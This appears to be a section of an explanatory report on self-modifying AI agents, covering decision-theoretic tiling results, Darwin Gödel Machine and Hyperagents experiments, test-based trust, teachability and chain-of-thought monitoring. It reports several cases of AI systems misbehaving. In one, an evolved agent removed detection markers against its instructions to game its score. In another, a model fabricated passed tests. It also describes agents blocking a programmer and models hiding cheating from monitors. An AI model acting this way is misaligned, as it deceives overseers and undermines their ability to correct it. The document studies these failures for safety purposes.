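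Dai's original version chooses one action at a time, without knowing what the agent will choose on other occasions. This can go wrong. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of having done so, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, pressing green has an expected value of $1 and pressing red $4.50, so it presses red. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green the other time, it would prefer to do that, because it doesn't trust its other choice and the change would guarantee it $10.

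The main theorem states conditions under which this can't happen. Suppose the cake-making robot makes one choice in the morning and another at noon. In the morning it can solder its circuits so that it is bound to bake a sponge at noon. It can also pretend to solder, or it can clean the tins. The expected utilities are:

| Morning | Sponge at noon | Biscuits at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend to solder | 6 | 5 |
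| Clean the tins | 8 | 9 |

The proof compares soldering with leaving the noon decision open:

1. Soldering is worth 6, as much as pretending to solder and then baking the sponge anyway. This assumes that nothing in the world rewards or punishes the rewiring itself.
2. If the robot is going to bake a sponge, it does better to clean the tins, which is worth 8.
3. If the noon action is open too, the best pair is clean tins and biscuits, worth 9.
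4. The robot expects that if it cleans the tins and then takes the noon action from the best pair, whichever that is, the result will be worth at least 9. This is an assumption about its estimates.
5. The robot is certain that the action it will judge best at noon, considering that choice alone, is the one from the best pair. This assumption fails in the case of the two buttons.
6. The robot is certain that it will follow its decision rule at noon. So cleaning the tins and deciding at noon is worth at least 9, and soldering isn't better.

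The robot relies only on the fact that its later choice will come from a certain rule. It doesn't have to predict that it will bake biscuits, which makes this an example of Vingean reflection. But it must value that choice as highly as if it had already worked out what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the principle that a successor's actions are unpredictable.

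The theorem also allows only very simple modifications. Each one fixes a single later action, always works, and can't lead to further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax these limits, but perhaps not completely. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. This is also a problem for Christiano's account, since the agent lacks a full record for the changes that matter most.

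The theorem shows that the robot doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The robot may still be indifferent, in which case it could remove a safeguard, as a Gödel machine with the relaxed rule could. The theorem also doesn't give the robot grounds for building a successor that reasons better than it does. An agent passes the theorem's test if it leaves its code alone, even if that means turning down every real upgrade.

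Demski and colleagues would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but it isn't yet compatible with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to use what it has since worked out, except when it would do better by ignoring it. They conjecture that some extra conditions on its beliefs would make this possible, but they haven't proved it.

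### An estimate that nobody can read

Probability makes it easier for an agent to approve a successor, but the designer may be no better off. If the robot has a formal proof that its upgrade is safe, she can run a proof checker on it. If the robot instead uses a logical inductor to put p at 0.1%, that number would come from the trades of a vast number of programs, with no list of steps for her to check. She could study the algorithm and the theorems about it, as she might study the axioms of ZFC, but those theorems don't establish that the current estimate is a good one.

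She could instead check whether the robot is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Checking cautious estimates about rare disasters takes a lot of data. If she has seen n independent successes and no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To confirm a rate below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 successors. If Christiano is right that only tens of changes matter, she might see 30, which would support a rate below 10%. She can test the robot's estimates on thousands of everyday questions, such as oven temperatures, but then she has to assume that it judges its successors equally well.

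Yudkowsky was willing to trust a statistical guarantee when its assumptions held. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, and every draw is independent and from the same barrel, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. But a much more intelligent successor isn't another draw from the same barrel. Christiano could answer that a well-calibrated agent knows this and will be less confident about unfamiliar successors. That is probably true, but the designer still has to find out whether her agent is well calibrated.

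She also can't tell from calibration whether the agent wants the right things. The block-stacking agent that blocked the programmer's hand may have been perfectly calibrated. Demski and colleagues hope to apply the same notion of trust in both directions between people and AI. People would trust an AI if they had no reason to wish that it decided differently. The researchers consider this question perhaps even more important than whether an AI trusts its successor. An AI would trust people if it had no wish to interfere when they decide to change it or switch it off. The block-stacking agent doesn't trust people in this sense, and a proof that its design tiles would only mean that its successors are likely not to trust them either.

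Yudkowsky expected designers to need estimates of their own. In the 2013 conversation, he imagined a mature theory of safe AI that would let them estimate how likely a mistake was at each point and how likely people were to notice it. They would let the system run by itself only when a well-defined calculation showed that supervising it any longer would do more harm than good. To make that calculation, designers need evidence about the system that doesn't depend only on its confidence in itself.

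## Accepting changes by testing and by reading explanations

One way to get such evidence is to run the new version and count how many tasks it solves. Most self-modifying systems of 2025 and 2026 accept changes on this basis. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the weights of its language model stay fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a practical substitute for Schmidhuber's design.

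### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The initial agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats the following cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that have high scores and few children. Every agent in the archive has some chance.
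2. A fixed prompt shows a language model the parent's code and the record of its attempt at a programming task, including the hidden tests and their results. The prompt asks for one improvement that would help with programming in general.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children go on to a larger set.
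5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the machine discards it.

A child may join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score only affects how often the machine later picks it as a parent. Keeping low-scoring children can help because a descendant may repair a clumsy new tool and make it useful. In the lineage of the best agent on one benchmark, the score twice fell below the parent's before rising again.

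Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Initial agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench (up to 200 tasks) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | The 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot | All of Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
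| SWE-bench | All of Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the agents became better programmers in general, since each agent was tested on a benchmark that wasn't used to evolve it. The changes are also easy to understand. One replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with a tool that replaces a single passage. Another made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks in the harness evolved on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% in the initial harness.

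The researchers also ran the machine with the initial agent making every change, so the improved agents never made any. Progress soon levelled off. In another comparison, they removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, and a single bad change then held back every later version.

They dropped proofs because nobody can prove, in practice and without restrictive assumptions, that a change to such an agent is beneficial. Even a tool for running tests may confuse a model that learned to work with a different one. Whether it helps depends on the weights, which nobody can read. This is a good reason not to demand a proof that a change raises the score, but narrower properties may still be provable, such as that the new harness never writes outside a certain folder.

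### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which the machine gamed its measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they used, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling any tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds when it had run none. The researchers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the goal of eliminating this fault.

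To detect imitated tool calls, the harness inserted special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Scores ran from 0 to 2, and an agent earned more than 1 on a task only if it showed no sign of imitation and used tools throughout. After 150 cycles, one agent had reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another had reached the perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent tool results.

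The agents could not see the detector's code while they modified themselves, and this kind of gaming occurred more often in runs where they could. The researchers caught the agent with the perfect score because they looked at what it had changed. Selecting by score alone would have favored it over the agent that had partly solved the problem.

### When the improvement procedure is editable too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the prompt used to request improvements never changes. The system can still get better at improving itself, but only because editing its own code is a programming task, like the tasks in the benchmark. If the benchmark consisted of writing poems, a higher score would not indicate that the system had become better at modifying itself.

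In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. The initial meta agent gets little more than the instruction to modify any part of the code. The best hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the older system's.

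The results on other kinds of task were more interesting. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 and the hyperagents scored 71%. Part of that gain is trivial, because the initial agent scored 0 only by giving its answers in the wrong format. But the researchers then took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, stopped them from changing further, and had them build graders for mathematical olympiad solutions. Within 50 cycles, their graders scored about 0.62, while the initial meta agent's median score after the same number of cycles was 0. The evolved meta agents had written themselves tools that help with any task, for tracking scores and storing lessons from earlier attempts.

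Some parts stayed out of the hyperagents' reach: the test tasks, the program that scores them, the model's weights and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. That rule gives each agent a weight of

w = s / (1 + n), with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))),

where a is the agent's score, n is the number of its working children and m is the average of the three highest scores. Suppose the three best agents score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, so that m = 0.45. If the best already has four children, its weight is 0.62/5, or about 0.12. The third-best, with no children, has a weight of 0.38 and is three times as likely to become a parent.

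In another experiment, hyperagents could rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. They reinvented several well-known search methods and reached an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the handmade rule. Each condition had only five runs, so the differences could be due to chance. The researchers did not let the hyperagents edit the scoring program, and one reason they give is to prevent gaming. The scoring program serves as a trusted kernel that measures performance instead of checking proofs.

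*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other systems that vary this scheme. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it is working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole line of descendants. An ordinary benchmark measures only how good the agent is now. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rating comes closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, in which the value of a rewrite includes all the later rewrites it makes possible. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Hyperagents with Gödel Agent, an earlier system that can also edit its own procedure for making changes.

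### What a clean record supports

If a new version completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, a designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Yudkowsky's figure for the same case, less than 1 in 1,000, is instead the chance that the next trial will fail. That chance is 1 in 1,002 if every failure rate was equally plausible before the trials.

An error rate of 0.3% may be fine for a coding assistant whose mistakes someone will notice, but it is far too high for a long series of unsupervised changes. A 99% chance that a million changes all go well requires a risk of about 10^−8 per change, and confirming that by testing alone would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

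The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that nobody chose the version because it passed them. Self-modifying systems routinely break the second assumption. Suppose a machine produces 80 variants and each fails 1% of the time. Each variant has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so about four of the 80 will. Those four would appear to have failure rates below 1%, though they are no better than the rest. The remedy is to test the chosen version again on new tasks. The Polyglot results may contain a mild case of this, since the best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used for selection but 30.7% of the whole benchmark. With only 50 tasks, this difference could also be due to chance.

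### When the circumstances change

Even a fresh set of trials supports conclusions only about cases drawn from the same distribution. This was Yudkowsky's main objection to relying on tests in the 2013 conversation that MIRI transcribed. He argued that a system that becomes much more intelligent will meet conditions its designers could not have varied beforehand, because those conditions arise only once the system is that capable. He doubted that testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. If some method did give 90%, he saw no reason not to do the extra work to reach 99.99999%.

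Steinhardt replied that the world changes constantly, not just on the day an AI becomes superintelligent. For example, a web address changes, and a program that depended on the old one stops working. He argued that a system that can't cope with such changes won't last long enough to become dangerous. He pointed to the human brain, where hardly any decision comes from a single place, so the rest keeps working if one part goes silent. Yudkowsky agreed that a system built to withstand many kinds of disturbance will also withstand some new ones. But he thought the brain was robust mainly against what had varied in its past. His example was high-fructose corn syrup, which surrounds people today but which their ancestors never encountered.

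Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt found the comparison misleading because Mars is such a restricted environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." Amodei said they disagreed about how to react to complexity, with Yudkowsky wanting to try harder for formal guarantees and Steinhardt wanting to think more statistically. Yudkowsky partly rejected this description because he didn't want to prove theorems about the environment.

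The later experiments support Steinhardt's view of changes that damage performance. The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed immediately and visibly when Zhang and colleagues moved it from programming to paper review. When a modification made a hyperagent accept 94% of papers, its accuracy dropped to 52%, and it tried to correct this in its next modification. Agents that had evolved only on Python tasks also did well in other programming languages.

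His reply is much weaker against changes that leave performance intact. A system has to handle new web addresses to survive, but it doesn't have to keep serving its designers' purpose. The agent that removed the markers coped well, and its score went up. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters, since people could learn from the small ones. Whether testing is enough depends partly on whether such warnings come, and the removed markers are at least a small, harmless one.

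### Changes that allow no trial run

Testing is safe only if a failed trial does limited harm. Some alignment researchers argue that a self-improving AI will eventually consider changes so complex that no trial can reveal their effects in time. For these changes, it would need what they call zero-shot reasoning, meaning reasoning reliable enough to solve a new kind of problem correctly on the first attempt. Without it, each change might look worthwhile, but a policy of making every change that looks this good might still lead to disaster.

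Critics of this argument expect a capable AI to notice for itself that changing one of its parts might damage its ability to fix mistakes. They expect it to try the change on a copy in a sandbox first and to leave alone anything it can't evaluate. One critic was confident they could make a better human being if they had a reasonably clear tool for modifying people and were allowed to test the result before committing to it.

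Much of the dispute concerned errors that cancel out. Suppose the cake-making robot's thermometer reads ten degrees too high, and its program compensates by aiming ten degrees above the recipe. If the robot repairs only the thermometer, the oven gets too hot. The critics said that the robot would notice this immediately and either undo the repair or find the other error. They are right about errors that burn the cakes, but the defenders were thinking of changes after which the system no longer classes the result as bad. If the robot changes its definition of a good cake from one that customers enjoy to one that they finish, it may start baking very small cakes, and the modified copy will rate them highly.

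A sandbox can catch this if the old version judges the new one by the old standard. Christiano proposes letting earlier versions supervise later ones in this way, and many changes then no longer have to be right without a trial. The exceptions are changes whose effects appear only outside the sandbox, or only after the old version can no longer reverse them. For example, testing a copy in toy kitchens can't show what it would do with control of a real power station.

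The two sides also disagreed about whether an AI would recognise how much theory it needs as soon as it can modify itself. The defenders doubted it, and the critics thought this doubt made the AI out to be far less sensible than a person. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports the defenders' view, since it could rewrite its harness long before it could predict what a rewrite would do. It did no damage because its designers gave it a sandbox, time limits and an archive to fall back on. Those precautions work for a coding agent that can't get out of its sandbox, but they aren't evidence that a more capable system would take precautions itself.

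### Edits that weaken later correction

Designers can respond to a bad change by reversing it or by teaching the system to do better. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that self-modification can remove the second option without any visible loss of performance. They call a system teachable if, after any series of changes it is permitted to make, it can still learn from new corrections and apply them generally. They divide a learning system into five parts, any of which an edit might alter. The examples in the table apply this scheme to the cake-making robot.

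| Part | What it covers | An edit that would make correction harder |
|---|---|---|
| H | The ideas the system can represent | The robot stops distinguishing puppies from toys |
| A | How new evidence changes it | Complaints count for a hundredth of what they did |
| M | Which edits it accepts | It rejects any edit that would restore the weight of complaints |
| S | Its memory and internal state | It deletes its record of past complaints |
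| R | What it treats as reward | It counts a customer's silence as approval |

Current safety methods mostly address R, by training on human preferences, and S, by monitoring. Wang and colleagues think this is not enough if the system can edit H, A and M. They don't assume that the system resists correction on purpose. If complaints tend to lower the robot's measured output, an edit that makes it less sensitive to complaints may score better.

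Their limit on capacity comes from statistical learning theory. Let K measure how rich the system's set of possible hypotheses is, and let m be the number of corrections it receives. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its success rates on those corrections and on new cases of the same kind differ by at most about √(K/m). With K = 100 and 10,000 corrections, this is 0.1. If the system's edits raise K to 10,000, the bound becomes 1 and guarantees nothing. The system could memorise each correction as an exception and behave as before everywhere else. The guarantee survives self-modification only if a single upper limit on K holds for every version that the permitted edits could produce. A finite K for each version isn't enough, because K could double with every edit.

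Wang and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- A system should accept an edit only if it passes two gates. One checks that the edit preserves or improves performance, and the other that the system's response to correction stays above a fixed minimum.
- Auditors should measure this response directly, by giving the system a standard set of corrections and recording how far its behaviour changes on cases outside the set.
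- Designers should reserve some of the system's capacity for learning from corrections, so that ordinary optimisation can't use it up.

They add that the gates protect nothing if the system can edit them, which again calls for a trusted kernel.

The theory gives a reason for concern but not a prediction. A system that loses this guarantee may still be able to learn, since large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data and often generalise well anyway. The experiment is also small. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier up to a set limit and compared it with one trained for more than twice as long. Accuracy was practically the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After both received the same corrections, accuracy on held-out cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The spread between runs was several times larger than that difference.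 Neither classifier edited itself, so the result at most illustrates how correction might weaken and doesn't establish that self-edits destroy it.

Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits on a system's actions are often the best immediate protection, but point out that, unlike teachability, such limits don't help when the rules themselves need to change. Critics may also object that teachability reduces performance, and Wang and colleagues propose keeping a limited reserve of it, much as a driver keeps a braking distance. The issue barely arises for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its weights are frozen and its researchers can restart from any agent in the archive. It would become pressing if such a system rewrote its own training code, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues name as a future direction.

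### Reading the reasons for a change

Tests don't show why a version passed, but a designer might hope to find out by reading the extensive records that self-modifying language-model agents leave. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each proposal and edit, and hyperagents write notes about their own development. After a modification made one hyperagent accept nearly every paper, the agent blamed phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the reviewer's instructions in its notes. Anyone can understand this explanation, and a designer can test it by putting the phrases back and changing nothing else.

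But a plausible explanation may be false or leave out what matters. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported six passed tests that it had never run, it also explained in detail what each had supposedly verified. The fabrication was visible only in the record of actual tool calls. The edit that removed the markers carried the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The comment accurately describes the new code and reads like routine tidying. To see the problem, a reader had to know that the detector relied on those markers.

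The newer reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but this text can omit things that affected the answer. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers slipped hints about the answer into the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. However, these questions could be answered without much writing. A model that needs many written steps to plan a complicated rewrite has less room to leave its plan out of the text.

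Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that reading a model's chain of thought was a good way to catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model during training for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

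If a self-modifying system keeps the versions whose explanations satisfy a reviewer, it selects for satisfying explanations, just as it selects for high scores. Some of these explanations will give better reasons for the changes, but others will only be better written. A designer can reduce this pressure by keeping the review separate from the selection, so that the wording of a version's notes doesn't affect whether it is kept. She can then treat an admitted exploit as strong evidence of a problem, and a clean explanation as weak evidence that there is none. For example, a reviewer who relied on the notes of Ganesan's research agents would have had no warning of two of the four exploits.
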